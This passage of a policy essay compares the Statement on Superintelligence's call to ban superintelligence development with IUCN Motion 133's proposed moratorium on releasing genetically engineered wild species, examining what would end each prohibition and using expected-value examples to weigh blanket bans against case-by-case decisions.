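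Scher and colleagues write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because it might cause human extinction. They regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. At that risk, the rule for ending a prohibition also favours keeping it unless the benefits are enormous, because release is worthwhile only if *G* is more than a ninth of *U*. Few people would say that any benefit is worth a ninth of everyone's survival.

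Forbidding development rather than release also makes sense on this view. A developer may be unable to control a superintelligent system while deciding whether to release it, so building the system could amount to releasing it. But forbidding development makes learning harder, because nobody can test the system that the scientists are supposed to agree about. They would have to rely on theory and weaker systems. If those could never justify a consensus, the prohibition would effectively be permanent.

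### A moratorium on engineered wild species

The second proposal went to a vote in October 2025 at the Abu Dhabi congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose more than 1,500 members include governments and conservation groups. *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (Motion 133) asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature, including those with gene drives. Research in containment could continue. The moratorium would last until the congress "formally votes to decide otherwise".

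| | Statement on Superintelligence | IUCN Motion 133 |
|---|---|---|
| What people could not do | Develop superintelligence | Release modified wild organisms that can spread |
| What would end the prohibition | Scientific consensus and public support | A vote of the congress |
| Who would decide | Not specified | IUCN's members |
| What would happen without a decision | Prohibition continues | Prohibition continues |

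The congress meets every four years, so members could have reconsidered the moratorium regularly. They could also have lifted it without new evidence, or kept it despite good evidence for ending it. Third World Network (2025) described the moratorium as lasting until people had dealt with the technology's environmental impacts, regulatory gaps, and ethical and cultural concerns. A member might have voted to end it once that had happened, but the motion did not make this a formal test. The superintelligence statement has the opposite weakness, since it describes the evidence but names nobody to judge it.

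IUCN members approved five amendments to the motion on 15 October and then rejected it (IUCN, *8th Sitting vote results*, 2025). Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that the motion lost by a single vote. In the debate, the Australian foundation Minderoo argued that the motion contradicted governments' obligations under the Convention on Biological Diversity, but several other members disagreed (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025*, 2025).

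The day before, members had adopted a policy of deciding about synthetic biology case by case. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) reports that 88 percent of the vote was in favour. IUCN (2025) says that nobody should interpret the policy as supporting or opposing the technology.

Opponents of the moratorium made much the same point as Wesseler about permanent benefits. Revive & Restore, which funds biotechnology for conservation, argued that it was the wrong time to restrict research because more than a million species face extinction. The National (2025) reports a similar warning in a public letter from scientists and organisations. The objection is fair for what researchers can learn only in the wild, but the motion allowed contained research. A species that dies out during a moratorium is a permanent loss caused by waiting only if the technology would have saved it.

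Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth, one of the supporters who relied on irreversibility, told Grist that the technology is highly risky and that "It's irreversible". She asked for robust risk assessments and the consent of Indigenous peoples first. The motion also called genetic engineering of wild species irreversible. This claim is too broad, because some modifications are much more reversible than others. Researchers have stopped gene drives in small cages, though without restoring the original populations. Some modified insects carry no gene drive to spread the change, including the mosquitoes released in Burkina Faso in August 2025. Grist reports that the project released 16,000 of them and that the authorities shut it down a week later.

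Differences like these favour case-by-case decisions, provided that regulators can tell the cases apart. Suppose every proposed organism has a 10 percent chance of proving harmful, and nobody expects further evidence. If harmful, half the organisms would cause an unrecoverable loss of 30 and the other half a loss of 2,010. The expected value of a release is 15 for the first kind and −183 for the second. Averaged over all proposed organisms, allowing every release is worth −84, prohibiting every release is worth 0, and allowing only the first kind is worth 7.5. But a blanket prohibition is better if regulators mistake more than about one in 12 of the second kind for the first.

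Governments have continued the argument. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the conference, which ended on 31 October 2026, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of living modified organisms.
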